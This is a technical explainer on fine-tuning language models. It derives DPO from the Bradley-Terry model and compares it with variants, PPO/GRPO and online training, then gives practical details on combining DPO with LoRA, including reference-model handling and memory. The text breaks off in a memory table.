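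Small differences may remain. Lee and colleagues found that PiSSA scored up to 1.67 points lower than LoRA at ranks of 32 and below, and slightly higher at 128 and 256, while DoRA gained about a point at rank 8. They also acknowledge that LoRA-One, a variant they did not test, beat LoRA by about 2% in a study that tuned learning rates. But someone choosing a parameterisation for supervised training could reasonably start with LoRA and focus on tuning its learning rate.

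All three studies used supervised objectives, so their conclusion may not hold for other objectives. In *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) found much larger differences between variants when the objective was RL with checkable rewards.

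## What does a preference objective ask the model to learn?

Each entry in a preference dataset has a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, where the subscripts stand for winner and loser. (From here on, $x$ is a prompt again, and $r$ is a reward instead of a LoRA rank.) The label shows which response someone liked better, but not by how much, and it doesn't score either response on its own. Training on such data requires an assumption about how comparisons relate to quality.

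### From comparisons to a reward

The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden score $r^*(x,y)$, and that the probability of someone preferring one response to another depends on the difference between their scores:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}}{e^{r^*(x,y_1)} + e^{r^*(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big)$$

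Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the probability. The model allows for disagreement and careless labels because it gives the lower-scored response some chance of being preferred. It can't represent a group of people who mostly prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because no set of scores produces such a cycle.

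RLHF uses this model in its first stage, to fit a reward model. This is a network with weights $\psi$ that reads a prompt and a response and returns one number. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\psi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}} \log \sigma\big(r_\psi(x,y_w) - r_\psi(x,y_l)\big)$$

The second stage freezes the reward model and trains the policy to score well on it without moving too far from the reference model:

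$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\psi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The constant $\beta$ is the amount of reward subtracted for each unit of KL divergence. The expectation is over the policy's own responses, so RLHF has to keep sampling them during training.

### Deriving DPO

Rafailov and colleagues showed that the second stage can be solved exactly on paper, and that the solution makes a separate reward model unnecessary. The main steps are below, and Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives every line of the algebra.

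Writing the KL divergence as an expectation puts both terms of the objective under one average. Dividing by $-\beta$ then turns the maximum into a minimum. Let $m(x,y) = e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, which is the reference model's probability for a response, rescaled according to its reward. The problem becomes

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log m(x,y)\big]$$

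This would be a KL divergence between $\pi$ and $m$ if $m$ summed to 1 over all responses. Dividing $m$ by its own sum, $Z(x)$, makes it a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{m(x,y)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y m(x,y)$$

The quantity to minimise is now $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions match, so the best possible policy is $\pi^*$.

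Suppose there are only two responses, with rewards 1 and 0, and the reference model gives each a probability of one half. With $\beta = 1$, $Z$ is 1.86 and the optimal policy gives them probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. With $\beta = 0.1$, the better response gets a probability of 0.99995. When $\beta$ is small, even a modest difference in reward therefore leads the optimal policy to put almost all its probability on the better response.

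For a real model, nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because it is a sum over every possible response. DPO never has to. Let $\rho^*$ be the optimal policy's log-ratio for a response, $\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Taking logarithms in the formula for $\pi^*$ and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\rho^*(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both responses in a pair. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the two rewards, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels:

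$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta(\rho^*_w - \rho^*_l)\big)$$

What remains is to put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ and fit it to the data, just as RLHF fits its reward model. Let $\rho$ be the log-ratio for $\pi_\theta$, $\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The DPO loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}} \log \sigma\big(\beta(\rho_w - \rho_l)\big)$$

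This is the reward-model loss with $\beta\rho$ as the reward, which explains the subtitle of the DPO paper, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

The derivation shows that DPO and RLHF have the same ideal solution, but not that they reach the same policy from a finite dataset. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that lowering the DPO loss doesn't guarantee any particular increase in expected reward. The loss is calculated on the responses in the dataset, whereas the expected reward depends on the responses that the policy would generate.

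### The gradient and a worked example

Differentiating the loss gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{\sigma\big(\beta(\rho_l - \rho_w)\big)}_{\text{pair weight}}\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The bracket on the right pushes the probability of the chosen response up, as SFT would, and that of the rejected response down. Each pair is weighted by the probability that the policy's implied reward assigns to the wrong ranking, so badly ranked pairs have the most influence.

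Take $\beta = 0.1$. At the start of training the policy is usually identical to the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero, the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$ and the weight is 0.5. Later, suppose the chosen response has a log-ratio of +2, which makes it about 7.4 times as probable as under the reference model, and the rejected one has a log-ratio of −1, which makes it about 0.37 times as probable. Then:

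- The margin is $0.1 \times (2 - (-1)) = 0.3$.
- The loss is $-\log \sigma(0.3) = 0.554$.
- The pair weight is $\sigma(-0.3) = 0.43$.

If the log-ratios were swapped, the margin would be −0.3, the loss 0.854 and the weight 0.57. The weight changes slowly with the margin, dropping to 0.1 only when the margin reaches 2.2, which at this $\beta$ requires a difference of 22 between the log-ratios. Most pairs therefore keep changing the model long after it has ranked them correctly.

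### Why the chosen response can become less likely

The loss depends on the two log-ratios only through their difference. Log-ratios of −2 and −5 give the same margin, loss and weight as +2 and −1, even though in the first case the chosen response has become much less probable than it was. Researchers call this likelihood displacement. Lambert gives the example of a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model in which the margin widened while the chosen responses became less probable.

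Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, worked out when this occurs. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. For a small step, the changes in log-probability are proportional to

$$\text{chosen: } \|g_w\|^2 - g_w\cdot g_l, \qquad \text{rejected: } g_w\cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2$$

The step raises the chosen response's log-probability directly, but lowering the rejected response's log-probability also lowers that of similar responses, often including the chosen one. With $g_w = (1,0)$ and $g_l = (2,1)$, the dot product is 2, so the chosen response's log-probability changes by $1 - 2 = -1$ and the rejected one's by $2 - 5 = -3$. Both fall, but the margin grows by 2. The gap in log-probability always widens for a small enough step on a single pair, since its change is $\|g_w - g_l\|^2$. Jian and colleagues state a similar guarantee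 for the probabilities themselves, which doesn't hold in general. In this example, a likely chosen response would lose more probability in absolute terms than a very unlikely rejected one.

The lost probability has to go to other responses, and the preference data contains no information about whether those are any good. Jian and colleagues' analysis suggests that much of it goes to the response that was already most probable. To test this, they trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO on five correct and five incorrect answers to 11 × 12, leaving out the model's most probable answer. The correct answers became more likely and the incorrect ones less likely, as intended, but the omitted answer also became more likely. The test used one prompt and a very small model, so it shows that the effect exists but not how much it matters. Lambert also writes that its practical impact is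 not well known.

A simple remedy is to add an SFT term on the chosen response, as Maiya and colleagues did in their persona training. The term may be unnecessary when the responses come from the current policy. Lanchantin and colleagues saw no substantial fall in the chosen responses' probabilities during online training on mathematics, and adding the SFT term did not help.

### What the variants change

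Researchers have proposed dozens of alternatives to the DPO loss, four of which recur in papers and software. In the table, $o$ is the odds of a response, $\bar\ell$ is its average log-probability per token, and $\lambda$, $\gamma$ and $z_0$ are explained below.

| Method | Loss for one example | Data | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta(\rho_w - \rho_l))$ | pairs | yes |
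| IPO | $\left(\rho_w - \rho_l - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$ | pairs | yes |
| KTO | $\lambda_D\,(1-\sigma(\beta(\rho - z_0)))$ if good, $\lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(\rho - z_0))$ if bad | single labelled responses | yes |
| ORPO | $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y_w) - \lambda\log\sigma(\log o_w - \log o_l)$ | pairs | no |
| SimPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta(\bar\ell_w - \bar\ell_l) - \gamma)$ | pairs | no |

**IPO** (identity preference optimisation) replaces the logistic curve with a squared error to reduce overfitting to preferences that look certain. Most datasets contain each pair only once, so the chosen response has won every recorded comparison, and the Bradley-Terry model fits such data best with an infinite difference in reward. The DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, whatever the value of $\beta$, so in the limit the KL penalty stops restraining the policy. IPO instead sets a target for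 the difference in log-ratios, which is 5 at $\beta = 0.1$. Differences of 3 and 7 both give a loss of 4, and training will reduce the difference of 7 towards the target. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a synthetic experiment in which IPO avoided the overfitting seen with DPO. However, *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that IPO keeps the ratio of the two responses' probabilities near the reference model's ratio but not the probabilities themselves, so likelihood displacement remains possible.

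**KTO** (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) learns from single responses, each labelled desirable or undesirable, rather than from pairs. This suits chat products with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, where users see only one answer to each prompt. In place of a second response, KTO compares each response's log-ratio with a baseline, $z_0$, which estimates how far the policy as a whole has moved from the reference model. The loss falls when the log-ratio of a desirable response rises above the baseline, or when that of an undesirable response falls below it. With $\beta = 0.1$, both $\lambda$s set to 1 and $z_0 = 0$, a desirable response with a log-ratio of +2 has a loss of 0.45, down from 0.5 at the start of training.

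The two $\lambda$s let a developer compensate for unequal numbers of good and bad examples. In *KTO* (2024), the paper that introduced the method, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded up to 90% of the desirable examples before training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. The model still matched or exceeded one trained with DPO on the full pairs. They also found that KTO worked on larger Llama models without SFT first, which none of the other methods they tested could do.

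**ORPO** (odds ratio preference optimisation) merges SFT and preference training into one stage. If a response has probability $p$, its odds are $p/(1-p)$, so a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4. ORPO's loss is the SFT loss plus a term, weighted by $\lambda$, that rewards higher odds for the chosen response than for the rejected one. It needs no reference model or separate SFT run. The SFT term also rewards raising the chosen response's own probability, which works against likelihood displacement.

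**SimPO** (simple preference optimisation) likewise drops the reference model, and it also adjusts for response length. DPO sums log-ratios over all the tokens, so a long response can build up a large margin from tiny changes to each token. SimPO instead uses the average log-probability per token and requires the chosen response to lead by a target margin $\gamma$. For example, ten tokens with a log-probability of −1 each total −10, while twenty tokens at −0.8 each total −16, so the longer response has the higher average despite its lower total.

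Developers also use length normalisation within DPO itself, which can make published values of $\beta$ misleading. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), a report on a family of open Swiss models, gives $\beta = 25$ for the offline DPO run and 0.1 for the online one. Because the offline loss was divided by response length, the two settings are equally strict for a response of 250 tokens (25/250 = 0.1), even though the published values differ by a factor of 250.

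*Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (Oi, Ukai and colleagues, 2026) applies the Bradley-Terry model to each successive prefix of the two responses instead of to the whole responses, which moves the sum over tokens outside the logarithm. Suppose two responses have two tokens each, with margins of +1 at the first position and −0.7 at the second. DPO uses the total margin of 0.3 and gives both positions a weight of 0.43. The new loss gives them weights of 0.27 and 0.67, so training concentrates on the position where the ranking is wrong. However, the token-level form of the loss compares the tenth token of one response with the tenth token of the other, and the two may be unrelated. The method also allows units larger than single tokens.

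### Do the variants improve on DPO?

As with the LoRA variants, a controlled comparison found that the differences mostly disappear. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with each of 20 losses, including DPO, using the same data and optimiser and five random seeds per loss. DPO averaged 49.8% on GSM8K. After a correction for multiple comparisons, none of the other losses was significantly better than DPO. SimPO was significantly worse, at 38.2%.

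The study had limited power to detect small improvements. ORPO scored 4.1 points higher than DPO, which would matter in practice, but the difference was not statistically significant in the corrected test. All the losses also used the same learning rate and $\beta = 0.1$, which probably put SimPO at a disadvantage. SimPO multiplies $\beta$ by a difference between per-token averages. That difference is usually below 1, so at $\beta = 0.1$ the product is usually below 0.1, while the target margin is 0.5. Almost every pair therefore gets a weight of about 0.6, whether or not the model has ranked it correctly.

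The ranking also depended on the size of the model. At 7 billion parameters, where Li used LoRA, SimPO came first with 85.8%, ahead of DPO with 83.9% and SFT with 76.4%. Formatting explains part of the gap, as the grading script could read SimPO's answers unusually easily, while SFT lost 3.9 points to correct answers in the wrong format. On MATH, a harder benchmark, five methods that had differed by 19.3 points on GSM8K at 1.5 billion parameters were within 0.54 points of one another. Li's results give no reason to choose a DPO variant for a general gain in accuracy. A developer with unpaired labels still has a good reason to use KTO, and one without enough memory for a reference model could use ORPO or SimPO. Lambert thinks the base model and the data matter far more than the choice among these losses.

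### PPO, GRPO and rewards that a program can check

DPO avoids reinforcement learning, which most large developers also use. The classic algorithm is PPO (proximal policy optimisation). It samples responses from the policy, obtains a reward for each, and estimates each token's advantage, which measures how much better the result was than expected. The expectation comes from a second trained network, the value model. PPO then makes tokens with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable. It also clips the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one, so changing the probability beyond a set limit before the policy samples again doesn't improve the objective further.

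GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) replaces the value model with an average. It samples $N$ responses $y^1, \dots, y^N$ to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's mean:

$$A_i = r(x,y^i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r(x,y^j)$$

The original version also divides by the standard deviation. With $q_{i,t}$ as the ratio of new to old probability for token $t$ of response $i$, the loss, leaving out any KL term, is

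$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i}\sum_{t} \min\big(q_{i,t}A_i,\; \text{clip}(q_{i,t},\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)\right]$$

If four responses earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, their advantages are +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. If all four earn the same reward, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

GRPO is closer to DPO than the formulas suggest. Take a group of two responses, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0. On the first update after sampling, the GRPO gradient is

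$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)$$

The bracketed term is the same as in the DPO gradient, and only the multiplier differs. In DPO the multiplier is $\beta$ times the pair weight, which shrinks as the policy's margin over the reference model grows, while in GRPO it stays at one half.

The reward in PPO or GRPO can come from any source. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) writes both algorithms with the same reward symbol, whether the reward comes from a reward model or a verifier, which is a program that checks the answer. Verifiable-reward RL uses a verifier. For Apertus 1.5, Xu and colleagues compared mathematical answers with known solutions, ran programs to check whether responses followed formatting instructions, and rewarded code only if it passed every test.

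Training against a verifier uses the same algorithm as RLHF but a different objective. A reward model is a statistical estimate of what people like, fitted to comparisons, whereas a verifier involves no comparisons and no Bradley-Terry model. If the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, the formula for $\pi^*$ multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$, before rescaling. A clear correct proof and a rambling correct proof therefore keep their relative odds from the reference model. A preference objective would favour the clear proof, but it may also favour a well-written proof that is wrong.

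Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with online DPO while varying the reward. They first used a verifier on mathematics problems, then a reward model on ordinary chat prompts, then both. For the mathematics problems, they paired a random correct answer as the chosen response with a random incorrect one as the rejected response. The DPO loss can therefore be used with a verifiable reward.

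| Training reward | Math500 accuracy (%) | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 27.8 |
| Verifier only | 58.7 | 34.9 |
| Reward model only | 35.0 | 50.4 |
| Both | 57.3 | 57.1 |

Math500 is a set of mathematics problems, and Arena-Hard uses another language model to judge open-ended answers. With the same loss function, training on the reward model made the language model much worse at mathematics. The prompts changed along with the reward, so the table doesn't fully isolate the reward's effect, but it shows that the name of a loss function is a poor guide to what a model will learn.

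### Offline and online training

The original DPO recipe is offline, meaning that its preference pairs exist before training starts, and another model often wrote them. As the policy changes, the pairs resemble its own outputs less and less. Online DPO continually replaces them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the procedure: sample several responses to each prompt from the current policy, score them with a reward model, take the best as chosen and the worst as rejected, apply the DPO loss, and repeat. This brings back the reward model and the sampling that DPO had removed, but not PPO's value model.

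Lanchantin and colleagues measured the benefit of the extra work. They varied $s$, the number of updates between refreshes of the model that generates the responses. Training is online when $s = 1$, offline when the model is never refreshed, and semi-online in between. AlpacaEval is another test with a language model as judge, and the version used here corrects for response length.

| Method | Math500 accuracy (%) | AlpacaEval win rate (%) |
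|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 27.3 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2 | 81.6 |
| Online DPO, $s = 1$ | 58.7 | 83.1 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 |

Offline DPO performed clearly worse than the other methods. Online DPO and GRPO were about equal in mathematics, as the similarity of their gradients would suggest. Semi-online DPO did nearly as well as both, reaching 58.9% in mathematics even with $s = 100$. Developers can therefore generate responses for many steps in parallel, since the generating model doesn't have to match the trained one exactly. The large chat gains may be overstated, because the reward model favoured length and responses grew longer during training. AlpacaEval corrects for length, but the correction may be imperfect.

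Online training amplifies flaws in the reward. *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, found offline DPO better than online DPO for a 9-billion-parameter European model on Danish tasks. The offline run gained about 0.6 points over the baseline and kept the gain, while the online run stayed within 0.2 points of the baseline. *CroCo* attributes this to the external reward model, because an online policy keeps adapting to that model's biases, whereas an offline run uses its scores only once, to label a fixed dataset. That can't be the whole explanation, since Lanchantin and colleagues also used an external reward model for chat, and online training did much better there. The reward model may well be less reliable in Danish than in English, and the differences in *CroCo* are small.

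Li's results also favour online training, but only on GSM8K, where a form of GRPO scored 58.0% at 1.5 billion parameters, against 54.4% for SFT and 49.1% for offline DPO. It had no advantage on MATH.

Offline pairs can be useful even if they don't resemble the policy's own responses, though Tülu 3 found that it helped to include some completions from the model being trained. Later work on delta learning argues that the gap in quality between the two responses matters more than their source. This fits the form of the loss, which depends only on a difference between the two responses. The open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 both took their chosen responses from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and their rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model.

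Xu and colleagues combined these methods to train Apertus 1.5, running SFT, then RL with verifiable rewards, then DPO. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the DPO stage was entirely online, with 12 responses per prompt and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model as judge. The same recipe made the 70-billion-parameter model's responses short and brittle. They fixed this by running offline DPO first, on about 246,000 pairs built from the responses of 24 other models, and then online DPO with eight responses per prompt. The preference stage raised the average score on their development benchmarks from 49.3% to 54.8% for the smaller model and from 55.3% to 61.2% for the larger one. Mathematics scores rose by 4 to 5 points, even though the RL stage had already trained mathematics directly. The order of RL and DPO is not settled, since Olmo 3 runs DPO first.

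In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert lists other recent models trained with offline or semi-online preference losses, including NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 and Liquid AI's LFM2. Lambert thinks DPO dependably produces a good model but not the best one, and that laboratories with enough engineers mostly use methods that can produce better models. Lambert recommends that smaller teams start with DPO on synthetic preference data, because it is simple and its results are close to those of RL.

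### The losses and the weights

As with SFT, none of the losses in this section determines which weights may change. Li's software relies on this. Each of its 51 training algorithms supplies only its loss, while the model, data pipeline and optimiser stay the same.

The derivation of DPO makes one assumption about the weights, which is that they can be set so that $\pi_\theta$ matches $\pi^*$, the best policy among all possible distributions over responses. No real network can match every distribution, and a network that can change only by a low-rank update can match even fewer. When the network can't match $\pi^*$, DPO and RLHF may arrive at different policies even with unlimited data, because they measure the remaining error differently. How often this happens with a small adapter can't be determined from the formulas alone, because it depends on how complicated a change the preferences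 require.

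## How are the two combined in one training run?

A run that combines DPO with LoRA computes the DPO loss on a model whose weight matrices are $W + sBA$, then updates only $A$ and $B$. The scaling factor $s$ is $\alpha/r$, where $r$ is LoRA's rank, not the reward. Combining the two requires no new theory, but it changes some practical details, most importantly where the reference model comes from.

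### One step of DPO with LoRA

Take one preference pair with $\beta = 0.1$. The loss depends on four log-probabilities, because the policy and the reference model each score both responses:

| | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | −40 | −55 |
| Reference model | −42 | −54 |
| Log-ratio | +2 | −1 |

These are the log-ratios from the earlier worked example, so the margin is 0.3, the loss 0.554 and the pair weight 0.43. The reference model's log-probabilities are constants. The derivative of the loss with respect to the policy's log-probability is −0.043 for the chosen response and +0.043 for the rejected one. Both have a magnitude of $\beta$ times the pair weight.

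Backpropagation carries these two numbers down through the layers. At any one matrix $W$, let $z_t$ be the vector that enters at token $t$, and $\bar h_t$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector that comes out. The gradient for the whole matrix is a sum over the tokens of both sequences:

$$G = \sum_t \bar h_t\, z_t^{\top}$$

Full fine-tuning uses $G$ directly. LoRA's gradients for $B$ and $A$, given earlier, can also be written as sums over tokens:

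$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial B} = s\,GA^{\top} = s\sum_t \bar h_t\,(Az_t)^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A} = s\,B^{\top}G = s\sum_t (B^{\top}\bar h_t)\,z_t^{\top}$$

Software avoids building $G$ by computing the sums on the right, where $Az_t$ and $B^{\top}\bar h_t$ have only 16 entries each at rank 16.

Within a step, the objective affects the update only through $G$. SFT on the chosen response would start backpropagation from −1 for that response and 0 for the other, and GRPO would start it from the advantages. The parameterisation determines only how $G$ is turned into a weight update. Over many steps, the objective and the parameterisation interact, because each update changes the weights at which the next $G$ is computed.

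A tiny example shows what LoRA does with $G$. Let $W$ be a 2 by 2 matrix, with rank 1, $s = 1$, a learning rate of 0.1 and plain gradient descent. Suppose

$$G = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad A = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

Full fine-tuning would change $W$ by $-0.1\,G$. LoRA's gradient for $B$ is the first column of $G$, so $B$ becomes $(-0.1, -0.3)$ and the change to $W$ is

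$$BA = \begin{bmatrix} -0.1 & 0 \\ -0.3 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

This matches full fine-tuning in the first column and leaves the second unchanged. If $G$ stayed the same, the second step would move $A$ to $(1.1, 0.14)$, and the second column would start to change too. LoRA can therefore learn which input directions to use, but only after $B$ has moved away from zero.

DPO also makes LoRA's proportional saving in computation a little smaller. By the earlier count of operations for an $N$ by $N$ matrix, the reference model's forward pass adds $N^2$ per token to both full fine-tuning and LoRA. Full DPO then takes $4N^2$ and LoRA DPO takes $3N^2 + 6Nr$. At rank 16, LoRA therefore needs about 0.76 times as many operations as full fine-tuning, compared with 0.67 times for SFT.

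### LoRA as full fine-tuning with a low-rank gradient

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-Pro*, describe the same step from the point of view of $W$. Changing $A$ along $g^A$ and $B$ along $g^B$ changes $W$ as if full fine-tuning had used the gradient

$$\tilde g = s\,B g^A + s\,g^B A$$

Substituting LoRA's own gradients gives

$$\tilde g = s^2\left(BB^{\top}G + GA^{\top}A\right)$$

Each term has rank at most $r$, so $\tilde g$ has rank at most $2r$, or 32 when $r = 16$. On the first step $B$ is zero, so only the second term remains. The equivalence is exact for very small steps, but a step of ordinary size adds a term proportional to the square of the learning rate, because $A$ and $B$ change at the same time.

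Nothing here depends on the loss, so DPO with LoRA is full-parameter DPO with a distorted gradient. Wang and colleagues suggest that the distortion may explain why LoRA sometimes performs worse, and their method reduces it. LoRA-Pro chooses $g^A$ and $g^B$ so that $\tilde g$ is as close as possible to $G$ in squared error. One might expect this to require $G$, which would defeat the purpose, but the solution needs only the ordinary LoRA gradients:

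$$g^A = \frac{1}{s^2}(B^{\top}B)^{-1}g^A_{\text{LoRA}} + XA$$

$$g^B = \frac{1}{s^2}\left[I - B(B^{\top}B)^{-1}B^{\top}\right]g^B_{\text{LoRA}}(AA^{\top})^{-1} - BX$$

The choice of $X$ doesn't affect $\tilde g$, because its contributions cancel. Wang and colleagues choose the $X$ that keeps both gradients close to LoRA's own. The formulas assume that $A$ and $B$ have full rank, which isn't true of $B$ at the start, so the first step has to be handled separately. Even with the best choice, $\tilde g$ leaves out any part of $G$ that lies outside both the column space of $B$ and the row space of $A$.

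They tested the method on Llama 2 7B at rank 8, with supervised data. On GSM8K, LoRA scored 42.1%, LoRA-Pro 57.6% and full fine-tuning 59.4%. These results probably exaggerate the gap between LoRA and LoRA-Pro, because every method used a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$. *One Rate Is Not Enough* (2026), which proposes a different LoRA variant, found that LoRA's best rate for the same model on other tasks was about ten times higher. The algebra is still useful because it shows exactly what LoRA loses from the objective's gradient.

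### The frozen weights as the reference model

Full-parameter DPO changes every weight, so it normally needs a separate frozen copy of the starting model to serve as the reference. LoRA leaves the starting weights intact. The software runs each layer as $Wz + sB(Az)$ to get the policy's log-probabilities, and leaves out the second term to get the reference model's. PyTorch's *disable_adapter* page describes a torchtune function that temporarily switches off every adapter in a model and then restores them. The reference still needs a forward pass, but no extra memory for weights.

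The starting loss provides a useful check on the software. Because $B$ starts at zero, the policy and the reference are the same model before the first update, so the DPO loss must start at $\log 2 \approx 0.693$, whatever the data and the value of $\beta$. Full-parameter DPO should also start at 0.693 if the policy and the reference are copies of the same model. Other losses have their own starting values, such as $(0 - 5)^2 = 25$ for IPO at $\beta = 0.1$.

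A different starting value means the two sets of log-probabilities come from different models or different calculations. The reference might be the wrong checkpoint or be stored at another numerical precision. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, would also cause a difference, so TRL disables it in both models by default. According to Hugging Face's TRL documentation page *DPO Trainer*, the reported loss is an average over each logging interval. The interval is ten steps by default, so the first reported value may be slightly below 0.693 even in a correct run.

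### DPO after SFT with LoRA

The adapter-off method can give the wrong reference model when SFT also used LoRA. After SFT, the model consists of the pretrained weights plus an SFT adapter. If a developer continues training that adapter with DPO and switches it off to get the reference, the reference is the pretrained model, not the SFT model that the standard recipe uses.

The starting loss can reveal the mistake. Suppose SFT raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 30 and that of the rejected one by 25. The margin then starts at $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$ and the loss at 0.474, instead of the correct 0 and 0.693. But if SFT had raised both by 30, the loss would start at 0.693 despite the mistake. The implicit rewards, $\beta\rho_w$ and $\beta\rho_l$, are a safer check. TRL logs them separately, and both should start at zero. In the second case, both would start at 3.

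If DPO uses the pretrained model as its reference instead of the SFT model, its ideal solution is a reweighted version of the pretrained model. That solution keeps what the model learned in SFT, such as when to stop writing, only to the extent that the preference labels favour it. The harm probably depends on how much SFT changed the model.

Version 0.7.10 of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* compares some of the remedies. Loading two complete models works but wastes memory. A developer can instead merge the SFT adapter into the base and train a new adapter on top. Switching off the new adapter then gives the SFT model, which is the correct reference for DPO. Merging is awkward after QLoRA, because the SFT adapter was trained to work with the rounding errors of a compressed base. Hugging Face warns that an ordinary merge into the uncompressed base lowers performance by 1 to 2% and causes more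 empty responses. It recommends compressing the base, merging, and converting the result to 16 bits. Using QLoRA for DPO as well then requires compressing the merged model again.

Another remedy is to load the SFT adapter twice, once as a trainable copy and once as a frozen reference, and switch between them on the same base model. The second copy adds only an adapter's worth of memory. Current versions of TRL may make this unnecessary, since Hugging Face now defines the default reference as the model's state before DPO starts. A developer using other software would need to check which reference it uses by default.

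The developer can also compute the reference log-probabilities in advance, with the SFT adapter switched on, and store two numbers per pair. For the 246,000 pairs in the offline run for Apertus 1.5, these would take up about 2 MB at four bytes per number. Training can then run without a reference model. This doesn't work with online DPO, where the responses don't exist in advance, or with the TRL option that updates the reference model during training.

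The remedies also differ in the rank of the weight change they allow. Continuing with one adapter limits the combined change from SFT and DPO to rank $r$, whereas training a new adapter after a merge allows a combined change of rank up to $2r$. An experiment that compares LoRA with full fine-tuning across both stages should therefore report which method it used. A DPO adapter trained on a merged SFT model also has to be used with that model, because applying it to the original base would leave out the SFT changes it was trained on top of.

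Anyone who later combines two adapters has to add their products, $B_1A_1 + B_2A_2$, and not their factors. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) works out the difference for two adapters that its experiment merges by weighted average. With equal weights, averaging the products gives each adapter's update a weight of one half. Averaging the factors first gives

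$$\frac{B_1 + B_2}{2}\cdot\frac{A_1 + A_2}{2} = \tfrac14 B_1A_1 + \tfrac14 B_2A_2 + \tfrac14\left(B_1A_2 + B_2A_1\right)$$

The last two products combine one adapter's input directions with the other's output directions, and neither training run optimised these combinations.

### Memory for an 8-billion-parameter model

The main practical reason to combine DPO with LoRA is to save memory. A common estimate for training with Adam is 16 bytes per trained parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 8 for Adam's two running averages. A frozen parameter takes only 2 bytes at 16-bit precision.

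Full DPO on 8 billion parameters therefore takes 128 GB for the policy and 16 GB for the reference model. For LoRA on all the matrices of Llama 3.1 8B, Thinking Machines Lab counts 0.70 billion trained parameters at rank 256, which implies about 44 million at rank 16. At 16 bytes per trained parameter, that is 11.2 GB at rank 256 and 0.7 GB at rank 16.

| Set-up | Frozen (GB) | Trained (GB) | Total (GB) |
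|---|---|---|---|
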